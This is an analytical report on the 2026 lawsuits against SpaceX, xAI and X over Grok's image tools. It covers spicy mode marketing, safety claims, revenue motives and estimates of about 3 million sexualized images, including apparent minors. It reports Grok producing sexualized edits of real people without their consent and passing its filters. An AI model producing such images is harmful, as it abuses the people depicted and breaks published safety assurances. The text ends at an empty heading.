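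Some users did work around the limits, and Virginia itself complains that people openly traded ways to do so. But the Reuters reporters asked plainly, and a reporter for The Verge got a topless video of a singer in August 2025 by choosing the Spicy setting, without asking for nudity. In both cases Grok did what its users requested or selected, and they had no limit to work around. The company's explanation fits best where Grok would have refused a direct request. Such refusals may have been common for images of young children, and the company could check its logs to see how common they were for images of adults.

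Whether the company acted "promptly" depends on the starting date. X announced its restrictions about two weeks after the surge began, and had limited image generation for non-paying users a few days before that. That isn't especially slow for a large software product. But the consumer groups had warned about spicy mode in August, and xAI had time to act before it gave everyone on X the editing tools. The company also says the misuse happened "earlier this year", although the surge started in the last days of December 2025.

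The claim about classifiers is in the present tense, so it may be accurate for November 2026 even if it wasn't true the previous winter. It is also compatible with nearly all the test results. A classifier can screen every image and still approve one it should have blocked, because it misjudged the image or because the company set the threshold too high.

The company may also have defined the forbidden category narrowly. Its statement refers to "explicit" images, whereas Reuters and the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted "sexualized" ones. A filter that caught all nudity could still let through thousands of fabricated pictures of women in bikinis, so the company could have screened every image and still allowed the flood of them in January. This would be an awkward defense, however, because X had itself treated revealing clothing as a problem on 14 January.

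One private case raises doubts about both the screening and the action against accounts. Michigan Public reports an allegation that the stepfather of a Wyoming woman in her twenties used Grok to generate about 7,000 sexually explicit images. If so, the software either failed to detect thousands of these images or detected them without stopping him. He may have made some or all of them before the company tightened its protections, but a limit on repeated sexual requests from one account should still have stopped him well short of 7,000.

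The company's reports of suspected online child exploitation give its answer some support. According to Silverman, Oregon alleges that xAI, starting in 2025, sent over 135,000 of these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. xAI was evidently detecting a good deal of suspicious material, though the total is not a count of images made with Grok. Citing data provided to Congress, Oregon also alleges that fewer than 13,500 of the reports, less than a tenth, were initially actionable, because the others lacked information that investigators needed.

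The company has not given a detailed public answer to the allegations about testing and design. Claims Journal noted that it did not address Reuters' detailed questions about Grok's sexualized images. KQED reported that the company asked the judge in the federal class action in California to pause the civil case while related criminal proceedings continue. A pause would delay when the company must explain, with documents, how it tested Grok's image tools before releasing them.

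## How was spicy mode marketed, and what were users told about safety?

Virginia and Oregon accuse the companies of offering a "spicy" version of Grok to people who wanted fewer limits while telling everyone on X that they did not tolerate sexual exploitation. The Virginia Attorney General's Office, in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, accuses SpaceX of failing to stop Grok from sexualizing people while "simultaneously promoting the safety" of the platform and the AI tool.

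### Where the slogans came from

Virginia cites Grok's early marketing, which said that Grok has a "rebellious streak", according to The Record, and that it would "answer spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems", as quoted by Rankin. Both phrases come from the same short passage of xAI's announcement of Grok in November 2023, more than two years before SpaceX bought xAI. In that passage, xAI also wrote that it had modeled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a comic science fiction story, and advised people who hate humor not to use Grok.

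Grok could only produce text at the time. That same week, Musk posted an example of its humor. Someone had asked Grok how to make an illegal drug, and Grok gave a mock recipe instead of real instructions, then told the user not to try it. So in 2023, a "spicy" answer meant a cheeky one about a subject that other chatbots would decline to discuss.

### From spicy answers to spicy videos

xAI added sexual content to Grok in stages. Grok got an image generator in August 2024. In February 2025 xAI gave it a voice mode with a choice of personalities, including one called "Sexy" that xAI marked as 18+. In July 2025 came "companions", animated characters that users could talk to, one of them a flirtatious anime woman who would strip to her lingerie. The 2023 announcement had not called Grok a companion.

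Grok Imagine launched on 4 August 2025 and became free to all users about three days later, according to the City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026). People who turned a picture into a video could choose among xAI's four presets, Custom, Normal, Fun and Spicy. "Fun" had been the name of Grok's joking mode since 2023. So by August 2025 the joking sense of "spicy" was covered by the Fun button, and the Spicy button was for sexual content.

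This change affected people beyond Grok's users. Unlike a spicy answer in 2023, which could offend the person who had asked for it, a spicy video could show somebody who had never opened the app. Consumer groups raised the problem within days. The Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI’s “Grok Imagine”* (2025), dated 14 August, called the Spicy mode "new" and asked state and federal authorities to investigate it under laws against deceptive trade practices, among others. Virginia and Oregon sued under similar laws fifteen months later.

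### Are the 2023 slogans fair evidence?

The phrase "rebellious streak" is poor evidence that executives were fully aware people could use Grok to make CSAM and nonconsensual intimate imagery. Virginia seems to cite it partly for that purpose, judging by The Record's summary. The phrase was a joke about a text chatbot's personality, and Grok had no image generator for another nine months. The August 2025 request is much better evidence of what executives knew, if xAI read it or the press coverage around it, because it concerned spicy mode itself and came four months before X users got the editing tools.

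The slogan about spicy questions is more useful to the state. In it, xAI told the public that Grok would accept certain requests that most other AI systems refused. This suggests that the company saw fewer refusals as a selling point from the beginning, and makes it harder for the company to argue that it didn't know its rivals were stricter. But a chatbot that will discuss a touchy subject is very different from an image tool that will undress a stranger, and plenty of people who disliked cautious chatbots in 2023 would have wanted the image tool to refuse.

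The companies can also cite the slogans in their defense, arguing that advertising Grok as rebellious warned consumers and that nobody who had read the advertising expected a cautious product. The states' best reply is probably that telling a woman in 2023 that Grok would answer spicy questions did not warn her about what it might do to her photographs in 2025.

### How the companies promoted the setting

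Several of the companies' opponents say xAI marketed spicy mode, but they give few examples. State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes* says that the 35 attorneys general who wrote to xAI in January 2026 blamed its marketing as well as its product choices, including the mode. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm that represents three victims in a class action, also alleges that xAI marketed a "Spicy Mode" and designed Grok, under Musk's direction, to create sexually explicit content. Because these are opponents' accusations, evidence of the marketing itself has to come from what xAI and Musk published.

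The most basic example of the marketing is the mode's name. "Spicy" is inviting but vague, since it doesn't mention nudity. An xAI employee was more explicit, saying that Grok Imagine could "do nudity", a remark that the Consumer Federation of America (2026) repeated in its January letter. One employee's remark is not an advertising campaign, but it does show that someone at xAI was willing to present the nudity in public as a feature rather than a fault to be fixed.

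Musk's posts reached far more people. According to the City of Baltimore, he joined in when users were tagging Grok in public threads and asking it to put people, often women and girls, in bikinis. On 31 December 2025 he shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, with the comment "Perfect", and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. The Consumer Federation of America complained that he had tried to turn the features into a joke.

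These posts are weaker evidence about spicy mode than they seem, because Musk could consent to a picture of himself and a bikini edit didn't require the Spicy setting. But they do suggest that he knew about the trend by December 31, two weeks before X announced its restrictions. They also gave users some reason to think that the company's owner found this sort of editing funny, and to doubt that the company would punish them for it.

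xAI described Grok more soberly to people who were deciding whether to install it. Its App Store listing presented an assistant designed to be "maximally truthful, useful, and curious". When the companions appeared in July 2025, the store rated the app as suitable for ages 12 and over. Apple bases these ratings on the developer's answers to a questionnaire, so a low rating is partly the developer's own claim about its product. Many parents look at the rating and never read a policy. If xAI left it at 12 after adding a setting for sexual video, the rating would be better evidence of deception than anything in the 2023 announcement. The City of Baltimore makes a related complaint, that the companies marketed Grok as a general-purpose consumer product without age verification or disclosures in proportion to the risks.

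### What the companies said about safety

The assurances that the states call deceptive are either rules about what people may do or claims about what the products would do.

X said it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation, and xAI's policies prohibited the sexual exploitation of children. According to Silverman, Oregon cites both and argues that the platforms did not provide the protection consumers had been led to expect. xAI's acceptable use policy also barred users from depicting real people's likenesses in a pornographic manner. The City of Baltimore notes that X allowed nudity only if it was consensual and showed adults.

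On 3 January 2026, Musk wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. The truth of that threat depended on whether X carried it out. On 14 January, the day X announced its restrictions, he wrote that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, a claim about the software that anyone could test. Reuters' reporters got sexualized pictures from Grok that same week, but the pictures weren't necessarily illegal, so they don't prove his claim false.

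Rankin reports that Virginia accuses the companies of falsely claiming to have "implemented and enforced safeguards" against consumers' "exposure" to harmful sexual images. In a statement that Stanciuc quotes, Jones made the broader claim that xAI and X had falsely told consumers "time and again" that they were being protected from abuses.

The table shows who is reported to have used each statement or act against the companies.

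| Statement or act | When | Who cites it |
|---|---|---|
| Grok has a "rebellious streak" | November 2023 | Virginia |
| Grok will answer "spicy questions" | November 2023 | Virginia |
| Grok Imagine has a Spicy setting | August 2025 | Virginia, Oregon, Baltimore, private plaintiffs |
| An xAI employee says it can "do nudity" | By August 2025 | Consumer Federation of America |
| Musk shares a Grok image of himself in a bikini | 31 December 2025 | Baltimore |
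| X has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation | Standing policy | Oregon |
| xAI prohibits the sexual exploitation of children | Standing policy | Oregon |
| X permits only consensual adult nudity | Standing policy | Baltimore |

"Zero tolerance" is the hardest of these to interpret. A natural reading is that X would remove every image it knew about and act against whoever had posted it, since nobody could sensibly expect that no such image would ever appear on a network with hundreds of millions of users. On that reading, it matters whether X knew about the images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found, nearly 30 percent of which were still up a week or more later. The Record says the week began when the images were "flagged", which suggests that someone had told X about them. Silverman says it began when they were "identified", which could mean only that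 the researchers had found them. The delay is hard to reconcile with zero tolerance if X had been told, but otherwise it shows poor detection, which is not obviously a broken promise.

The Record adds that many of the images remained accessible at separate web addresses even after X had deleted the posts containing them. This is a problem for X on either account, because it had evidently already decided that the images should be removed.

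The companies can point to their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to Silverman, Oregon's figures show that xAI and X Corp. together sent 116,850 reports of suspected online child exploitation in December 2025 and 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon treats the increase of almost 90 percent as evidence that Grok's safeguards were failing. Reports could also have increased because the companies had started looking harder, or because they were enforcing their policy against a sudden wave of abuse. All three explanations could be partly right, and the totals don't distinguish between them.

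### Who could have been misled?

In an ordinary deception case, a customer buys a product because of a false claim about it. Virginia and Oregon are also concerned about people who never asked Grok for anything, probably including many of the "millions of Virginians" with X accounts for whom Jones says he is suing.

SpaceX's own figures, which Oregon cites, suggest that nearly four in five users of X and Grok did not use Grok's AI features in a typical month. About 550 million people a month used X and Grok in the year to March 2026, while about 117 million a month used the AI features, Silverman reports. The two figures may not cover exactly the same period. Grok's editing tools could still alter pictures posted by people who did not use the features.

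The states argue, roughly, that the companies' promotion of spicy mode and their safety assurances reached different people. A man who wants sexual content hears about spicy mode because the companies promote it to people like him. A woman who uses X to post family photos has no reason to look at Grok's video presets. If she knows anything about the companies' position, it is that X bans nonconsensual nudity and xAI forbids pornographic images of real people. So she keeps posting, and one day a man who acted on the promotion asks Grok to undress her.

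The City of Baltimore alleges the same risk in its own suit. It says that any photograph residents uploaded, of themselves or their children, could become a sexually degrading deepfake without their knowledge, and that residents encountered such images simply by using a mainstream social network. Virginia's word "exposure" covers these viewers too. For them, the false assurance would be about what they would see on X, whether or not anyone had altered their own pictures.

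The argument is weak on reliance. Few people read a social network's rules before they post a photo, and someone who never read an assurance can't easily have relied on it. The January statements were much more prominent, but they came after the surge had begun, so they can't explain why people had posted the pictures that Grok altered in December. At most they persuaded people to stay on X or leave their old photos up. How much reliance the states have to show depends on their statutes.

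Even users who understood the risk had few good options. The attorneys general evidently agreed, since their January demands, as listed by the Washington State Attorney General's Office, included control over Grok's edits. Without that control, a careful user could take her pictures down or make her account private, but either would defeat much of the purpose of being on X.

### Can a permissive product and a strict ban go together?

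The companies can reasonably answer the charge of contradiction by saying that a business can permit sexual content and forbid the nonconsensual kind, as many do. A pornography website may require proof that every performer is an adult who agreed to appear, and hosting nudity doesn't make that requirement insincere. X's rules draw a similar line, as does Musk's stated rule that Grok may show imaginary adults topless but not real ones. Someone who read all of the companies' messages together could have concluded that Grok would draw imaginary people nude but refuse to undress real ones.

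This answer seems right, but it rebuts only the claim that the two messages contradict each other. Spicy mode doesn't prove by itself that the safety policies were false, and Rayfield's remark that the companies promoted missing safeguards as "spicy mode" overlooks the difference between permitting nudity and permitting abuse. The states can still accept that the messages are consistent and argue that Grok didn't behave as the messages described. If they are consistent in this way, consumers were entitled to expect Grok to refuse to undress a real woman, and the states allege that it often didn't refuse.

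The companies could argue that an acceptable use policy forbids users to do certain things without guaranteeing that they will obey. This is a fair defense for most of what appears on X, because users write the posts and take the photographs. It is less convincing for Grok, because when someone asks for a forbidden picture, the company's own software either makes it or refuses. The City of Baltimore argues on these grounds that the companies were breaking their own rules through Grok. That may go too far, since a person still has to make the request. But an ordinary reader told that xAI forbids pornographic images of real people would probably assume that xAI had also tried to stop its own product from making them.

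Oregon also accuses the companies of failing to disclose known risks, according to Silverman. This claim doesn't depend on any conflict between messages. Even if every policy was sincere and spicy mode was meant only for imaginary adults, X could still have told people, when they posted a photograph, that strangers could ask Grok to alter it and that its filters might not stop a sexual version. Such a notice would have been easy to write, though it might have discouraged many people from posting.

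## Was spicy mode a way to win users and make money?

Virginia alleges that Musk and his colleagues turned to sexual content because Grok trailed other chatbots. The state says the companies dropped limits that their rivals kept and marketed spicy mode "to push its lagging product, Grok, to tens of millions of new users". It says people came for the sexual images and the companies profited. The Record reports a further allegation that Musk led this decision himself, when other developers were becoming worried about such images. According to Silverman, Oregon makes the milder claim that the companies used the setting to distinguish Grok from its competitors and attract users.

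Grok clearly trailed its rivals, and there is decent evidence that its developer was trying to increase engagement. The evidence that spicy mode brought in many of Grok's new users is much weaker, and nobody outside the companies knows how much money the mode made.

### Was Grok a "lagging product"?

Two of the companies have said in court that Grok trailed ChatGPT in users. On 25 August 2025, three weeks after Grok Imagine came out, X Corp. and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas. *xai vs apple and openai* (2025), their complaint, accuses Apple and OpenAI of working together to "prevent innovators like X and xAI from competing" and puts ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market at 80 percent or more. That filing would make it hard for the companies to argue in Virginia that Grok was doing well at the time.

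But X Corp. and xAI said Grok was behind because Apple had built ChatGPT into the iPhone and shut out competitors. That doesn't conflict with Virginia's theory, since a company that feels shut out of the usual ways to reach customers may look for unusual ones.

"Lagging" is a less fair description of xAI's technology. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, scored at or near the top of several benchmarks. xAI's main problem was getting people to use Grok. This arguably makes Virginia's theory more plausible, because a developer with a good model and few users has a reason to add features that its rivals won't copy.

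Outside estimates also put Grok well behind, although they vary a lot. Similarweb, which measures web traffic, estimated that Grok received about 3 percent of worldwide visits to chatbot websites at the start of January 2026, compared with roughly 65 percent for ChatGPT. Apptopia, which tracks apps, estimated Grok's share of the US market at 14 percent in December 2025. The firms cover different places and kinds of use, so both estimates could be right.

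### Did the companies choose sexual content to catch up?

The most direct public evidence of motive is a February 2026 Washington Post report, based largely on accounts from former employees. The Post reported that Musk had pushed xAI's staff to increase "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend with Grok, and that xAI had embraced sexual material as part of this effort. If this is true, somebody at xAI probably discussed the connection in writing. But former employees can have grievances, and a company can want more engagement without wanting abuse.

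The attorneys general have been blunter in public than any document released so far. Jones said in a statement quoted by Rankin that xAI had let Grok's creators "sideline consent to turn a profit". *States Escalate AI Deepfake Crackdown as Oregon and Virginia Sue SpaceX* (2026), a Bearing Drift blog post, summarizes a CBS News interview that Rayfield gave after the filings. According to the post, he said that AI companies compete fiercely for relevance and market share and make calculated business decisions when they fall behind. He argued that a product that sexualizes images helped draw subscribers, bring in money and raise Grok's profile, and that some firms treat the legal risk as a cost of doing business.

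Rayfield may be right, but he was explaining how such companies behave and, at least in Bearing Drift's summary, cited no subscription figures or internal messages. A week earlier, Oregon had also sued OpenAI, the market leader, for $2 billion over allegations that ChatGPT endangers children. If OpenAI neglects safety too, as Oregon alleges, falling behind can't be the whole explanation.

Before the states sued, the plaintiff in a private class action filed in California on 23 January 2026 alleged that xAI knew the danger to women and girls but chose to "capitalize" on the internet's appetite for humiliating sexual images, Bloomberg Government reported. She sued three weeks after the surge began, before any court could have ordered xAI to hand over records of its reasoning, so her allegation is an inference from what Grok did. The states' similar allegation may rest partly on the same inference.

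Musk might have approved spicy mode even if he expected to make nothing from it. He had promoted Grok since 2023 as a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals, and he defended upper-body nudity of imaginary adults by comparing it to R-rated films. Most likely he thought both that adults should be able to have spicy mode and that it would be popular.

Seeing a market for sexual content is also not wrong in itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, though the company later postponed the plan. The Record quotes Virginia's complaint as saying that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits", a description that would also fit OpenAI's plan. Virginia's more serious allegation is that the companies pursued the opportunity while removing or omitting safeguards that would have protected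 real people. To prove it, the state would want evidence that somebody proposed such a safeguard and the companies rejected it because they would have lost users or money.

### Did spicy mode bring in the users?

Grok grew quickly around the time of the scandal. The main figures are these:

| Measure | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's share of the US chatbot market, January 2025 | 1.9% | Apptopia, reported by Reuters |
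| The same, December 2025 | 14% | Apptopia, reported by Reuters |
| The same, January 2026 | 17.8% | Apptopia, reported by Reuters |
| Average daily downloads of the Grok app worldwide, 1–19 January 2026 | Up 72% on the same days in December | Sensor Tower, reported by The Washington Post |
| Monthly users of X and Grok together, year to 31 March 2026 | About 550 million | SpaceX filings, cited by Oregon |
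| Monthly users of Grok's AI features, as of 31 March 2026 | About 117 million | SpaceX filings, cited by Oregon |

The states' best evidence is the increase in downloads. They rose 72 percent within a month, just as millions of people were hearing that Grok would undress anybody. The Record makes a stronger claim, that Grok's user base "exploded overnight" in December.

But Grok's share of the US market had already risen from 1.9 to 14 percent by December, so about three quarters of the year's increase came before January. Some of that earlier growth may have been due to spicy mode, which had been available since August, but the figures can't separate its effect from everything else that xAI did in 2025. For example, xAI made Grok 4 free worldwide less than a week after it released Grok Imagine, and a person who installed the app that month might have wanted the free chatbot rather than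 sexual videos.

In January, too, other events could have drawn people to Grok. X had just added editing controls to the pictures on its huge social network, which would probably have increased the use of Grok's image tools even if they had blocked every sexual request. The US capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January drew people to X for news, and they could also see Grok there. The scandal also publicized Grok, and some people surely downloaded the app out of curiosity or to check the reports.

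A rise in activity also doesn't necessarily mean a rise in users. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) in the California case puts the number of Grok images posted to X at more than 4.4 million in nine days, beginning in December 2025. A few hundred thousand people making a dozen or so images each could have produced that many. Most of them could have had X accounts for years and been new only to Grok's image tools.

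The SpaceX figures that Oregon cites can't settle the question because they include no earlier figures for comparison. The figure of 550 million users covers a twelve-month period. If it is an average, 50 million extra users in January alone would raise it by only about 4 million, so a surge would be very hard to see. The figure is also lower than the roughly 600 million monthly users of X and Grok that xAI claimed in early January 2026, perhaps because the companies counted differently.

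The figure of 117 million is more useful because it covers only people who used Grok's AI features. If Grok had no more than about 97 million such users in July 2025, at least 20 million of the 117 million were new since the launch of spicy mode. That seems quite likely given Grok's small market share then. It would show that Grok reached tens of millions of new users, as Virginia says the companies intended, but not that spicy mode drew them. X had hundreds of millions of users, and the companies could have pushed Grok to many of them just by putting a button under every post.

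January's growth is also hard to attribute to the Spicy setting, because many of that month's images didn't require it. Sexual images could have caused much of the growth while the setting caused little of it. If so, Virginia would still have an argument about weak safeguards, but the growth would be poor evidence that marketing spicy mode had worked.

Sexual images likely accounted for a meaningful part of the January jump in downloads, given how close the timing was, but probably for a much smaller part of Grok's growth over the whole year.

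The companies could test this more directly. xAI released Grok Imagine first to paying users of its iPhone app, so analysts could compare iPhone and Android sign-ups in those first days. They could also compare Indonesia and Malaysia, which blocked Grok in January, with neighbors such as Singapore, which did not. X restricted edits of real people on 14 January, and if those edits had been the main attraction, the number of new users should have fallen soon afterwards. These comparisons would be imperfect, but each would be more informative than two curves that rise at the same time.

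### What was free, and what did people pay for?

Grok Imagine was free for most of its first five months. It was limited to subscribers for only about three days in August 2025, and by mid-August the Consumer Federation of America was complaining that the spicy feature let "all users" create nude videos. X's editing tools were also free when they reached all users in December. Non-paying users lost some of this access around 9 January 2026, when the @grok account began telling them that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images.

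Four subscriptions are relevant. The prices below are the standard monthly US prices on the web in January 2026.

| Subscription | Price | What it had to do with sexual images |
|---|---|---|
| X Premium | $8 | Let a user keep making images through @grok after the January restriction |
| X Premium+ | $40 | Included Grok Imagine at launch, and kept @grok's image features in January |
| SuperGrok | $30 | Included Grok Imagine at launch, in Grok's own app |
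| SuperGrok Heavy | $300 | Gave the highest limits and xAI's most powerful model |

These subscriptions all included more than spicy mode. X Premium also came with a blue check mark and fewer advertisements, and SuperGrok allowed more use of the chatbot. So even a complete list of subscribers wouldn't show how many had paid for sexual images.

Free access fits Virginia's theory that spicy mode was a way to win users better than its theory that the mode was a way to make money. A company that mainly wanted to sell sexual videos probably wouldn't start giving them away after three days, but one that wanted to reach tens of millions of people might, treating the cost of generating the videos as a kind of advertising. It could still hope to earn money later, since many apps offer limited free use and charge the heaviest users for more. Sexual images would suit that approach if the people who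 make them tend to make many.

### Did the January restriction make the images profitable?

Virginia alleges that limiting image generation to paying users didn't stop people from making nonconsensual sexual images, and that "it simply made that generation profitable" (quoted by Rankin). The British prime minister's office had complained within a day of the restriction that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". In their January letter, the attorneys general also rejected a paywall as a solution, according to Kelley Drye's summary.

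The claim is partly right. When a free user asked @grok to undress someone, the company paid for the computing and received nothing from that user. After the restriction, anyone who got a picture by making the same request through @grok was paying the company at least $8 a month.

This doesn't mean the company made a profit, or even that it took in more money than before. Many subscribers had been paying for months for other reasons, and would have paid their $8 whether or not they made images. The restriction raised revenue only if it persuaded new people to subscribe, or existing subscribers to stay. Someone who was told to pay for a fake nude could often make it for free instead. The Verge reported that free users could still edit pictures with X's own editing control, and Grok's separate app and website still worked too.

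Even a popular paywall would have made little difference to the developer's finances. Suppose a million people bought X Premium only because of the restriction, which is probably far too high an estimate. They would have paid $8 million a month, or $24 million a quarter, before app stores took their share. Bloomberg reported that xAI lost $1.46 billion in the third quarter of 2025 on revenue of $107 million. An extra $24 million would have added noticeably to that revenue but covered less than 2 percent of the loss.

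Virginia doesn't need to show that the developer was profitable overall, because a company can gain from unlawful conduct and still lose money. The size of the gain still matters, because both states want the courts to make the companies give up money they gained unlawfully. If the restriction brought in a few hundred thousand dollars, that part of the case would be worth very little.

### Could the paywall have been a safeguard?

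X gave a different reason for limiting @grok's image features to paid subscribers. In its 14 January announcement, it said the limit added a layer of protection by helping to ensure that it could hold people accountable if they used the account to break the law or X's rules. Paying by card usually leaves a name and a billing record, and a person who knows the police could trace the payment may be less willing to make an illegal image. A subscription requirement also immediately excludes most potential abusers, since most X users don't pay.

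The New York Times reported that the number of images dropped significantly after X restricted them to paying users. That drop began before X announced its ban on editing real people into revealing clothing. The attorneys general also conceded that the volume had fallen, and the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Letter to x AI* (2026) repeats this, but their concession is weaker evidence of the paywall's effect because it came after X had announced the ban.

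However, a paywall is a poor way to identify people. Someone who subscribes through an iPhone pays Apple, which doesn't pass the card details on to X, and others use prepaid cards. Even when X knows who a subscriber is, that doesn't protect the person in the picture unless X detects the abuse and acts on it. A real safeguard would also have covered every way of making the images, but people who hadn't paid could still use the editing control and the app.

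X's ban of 14 January counts against the idea that it meant to sell these images. The ban came about five days after the restriction and applied to subscribers too. Anyone who had subscribed to undress strangers would have lost the feature, in most cases before being charged for a second month. X was under heavy pressure from governments by then, so the ban doesn't prove good intentions, but a company with a serious plan to profit from the paywall would probably have defended it for longer.

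The restriction looks most like a hurried attempt to reduce the number of images while X worked on something better. X could put the existing paywall in front of @grok much faster than it could build a reliable filter. This explanation is more innocent than Virginia's, but X still knew for those five days what people were doing with the tool and let subscribers continue. It could have switched off @grok's image editing for everyone just as quickly, which would have protected more people.

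### Advertising, attention and investors

X can make money from popular images through advertising as well as subscriptions. It can earn more when people spend more time looking at posts, whatever the posts contain. In a statement, Jones accused xAI of putting "growth and engagement" ahead of safety. But the main press accounts of the two suits don't report any advertising figures, or any allegation that X sold advertisements to run beside these images.

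The fake nudes could easily have reduced X's advertising revenue, since most large brands don't want their advertisements beside them. X knew how much losing advertisers could cost. In 2024 it sued a group of them, accusing them of an illegal boycott. A fair estimate of what X gained from the images would have to subtract any advertising revenue it lost because of them.

User growth may also have helped the companies attract investors. On 6 January 2026, in the middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion and said it had about 600 million monthly users. Investors in a company that is losing over a billion dollars a quarter are betting on its future profits, so they look closely at how many people use its products. If spicy mode made Grok seem more popular, it could have raised xAI's value by far more than it earned in subscriptions. There is no sign that it affected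 this deal, and investors must have settled most of the terms before the surge began.

According to AI Productivity's *SpaceX IPO Filing Names Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Litigation Risk*, SpaceX told investors that spicy mode was one of its legal risks when it filed to sell shares to the public. SpaceX also reportedly said that it had set aside more than $500 million for possible losses from litigation, but didn't say how much of that was for Grok. The article is not very reliable, since it describes SpaceX and xAI as separate companies when SpaceX had already bought xAI.

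That omission matters because the figure is easy to misuse. US accounting rules require a company to set money aside for a legal claim when it thinks a loss is probable and can reasonably estimate the amount. A company of SpaceX's size faces many kinds of claims, so the $500 million could have little to do with sexual images. Naming a risk also isn't an admission of fault, because companies list anything that might hurt the share price, partly so that shareholders can't later accuse them of hiding it. The filing does show that SpaceX's management thought spicy mode could cost the company money. In October, SpaceX added the more specific warning, which Stanciuc reported, that Virginia was considering legal action.

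### Which records would show motive and profit?

Subscription records would be the best place to start. Companies usually log the screen from which a customer subscribes, so X could count how many people signed up just after @grok refused them an image and compare the total with a normal week. To use invented numbers, if X usually gained 20,000 subscribers a day and gained 30,000 a day for the five days after the restriction, the extra 50,000 people would have paid $400,000 for their first month at $8 each. Some of them would have wanted harmless pictures, so X would also need to check what they made and how many canceled after 14 January.

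For spicy mode itself, the records would need to go back to August 2025. The companies could check how many new subscribers chose Spicy on their first day, how often they used it again, and whether they kept paying longer than other subscribers. They would also have to subtract the cost of generating the videos. Virginia's claim about profit would be weak if few subscribers ever used the setting, however bad the images were. But if a large share of new subscribers used it heavily, the companies would find it hard to argue that they gained nothing from it.

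Showing motive would take different documents. Before launching a feature, a technology company normally forecasts how many users it will attract and often tests it on a small group. The states would want any forecast or test that mentions Spicy, the messages in which Musk and others decided to release it, and any warning from staff that it would be used on real people. They would want the same kinds of records for two later decisions, opening the editing tools to all of X in December and restricting @grok to subscribers in January. A message from 8 or 9 January about how to trace abusers would support X's explanation for the restriction, while one with a forecast of more subscriptions would support Virginia's.

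Other plaintiffs may get some of these records first. The City of Baltimore sued eight months before the states did. Devin Kim, the former engineer in the Sanford Heisler case, is suing over retaliation, so the judge may let his lawyers see how managers responded to employees' safety concerns, though perhaps nothing about revenue. Apple and Google have their own records of subscriptions bought through their app stores, which the states could use to check some of the defendants' figures.

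## How many sexual images did Grok make, and how many can be traced to spicy mode?

The two largest studies estimate that Grok posted between 1.8 and 3 million sexualized images on X in about ten days around New Year 2026. Neither reports how many came from spicy mode. Probably very few did, because the studies covered pictures that Grok posted publicly on X, which people could make without the setting. The studies did not include the videos people made with spicy mode in Grok's own app.

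### The estimate of 3 million

Both states rely on the higher figure, which comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The center randomly sampled 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok made between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026, counted the sexualized ones, and used that count to estimate the total. The counts and totals below are the center's, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The last column adds 95 percent intervals, which account only for sampling error.

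| Category | Images in the sample | Share of the sample | Estimated total | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexualized images of adults or children | 12,995 | 65% | 3,002,712 | 2.97 to 3.03 million |
| Sexualized images that appear to show children | 101 | 0.5% | 23,338 | About 19,000 to 28,000 |

Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X. If the center had happened to draw ten more images of children, its estimate for children would have been about 2,300 higher. Chance affects the total of 3 million much less, because that total is based on nearly 13,000 images.

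Oregon also cites the center's figures as rates. Over eleven days, 3 million images is about 190 a minute, and 23,338 is one every 41 seconds. These rates are averages for a peak period, so they shouldn't be applied to the rest of January. X limited @grok's image features to paying users just as the study period ended, and the number of images then fell.

Errors in sorting the images could affect the estimated total more than chance. The center used an AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify the images, and Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) gives its F1 score as 95 percent. This score combines precision (the share of flagged images that were sexualized) with recall (the share of sexualized images that the model flagged). If both were 95 percent, the wrongly flagged images would offset the missed ones, and the total would be about right. But a model with 91 percent precision and 99 percent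 recall would have almost the same score, and the true total would then be about 2.8 million. If those percentages were reversed, it would be about 3.3 million.

According to Red Hot Cyber, the center also checked the images of apparent children by hand, which should have removed most of the model's false alarms. The center could still judge ages only by appearance, and some of the people in the images may not exist.

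### What did the center count as sexualized?

Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* quotes the center's definition of a sexualized image, which is a photorealistic picture of a person in a sexual position or situation, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. This definition includes both explicit nudes and ordinary beach pictures, so the 3 million estimate is not a count of nudes.

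Nudes may have been a small minority of Grok's images on X. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Grok typically refused to generate nude images but complied when users asked it to put people in revealing clothes. Some images without nudity were still degrading, such as those showing women drenched in fluids or holding sex toys.

The estimate of 3 million isn't a count of nonconsensual images either, because it could include pictures of imaginary women and of real women who had asked to see themselves in a bikini. Engadget notes that the center did not examine the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from pictures Grok made from text alone. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) adds that the center did not say how many images people had made without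 the subject's consent.

There is good evidence that many of the images were edits of other people's photographs, but there is no total. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Reuters counted 102 public requests in ten minutes for Grok to put people in bikinis.

The 23,000 images of apparent children may not all have been illegal either. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) uses a separate category, "exploitative", for sexually suggestive images of identified child victims that may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A picture of a child in swimwear might not meet that definition either. However, the 23,000 excludes about 9,900 sexualized cartoon images of children, which were estimated separately.

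Oregon's claim that nearly 30 percent of the sexualized images of children stayed public comes from the same sample. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that 29 of the 101 images were still up on 15 January. That was a week after the study period ended, so Oregon's "week or more" may be counted from when the last images were posted rather than from when anyone told X about them.

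### Do other counts agree?

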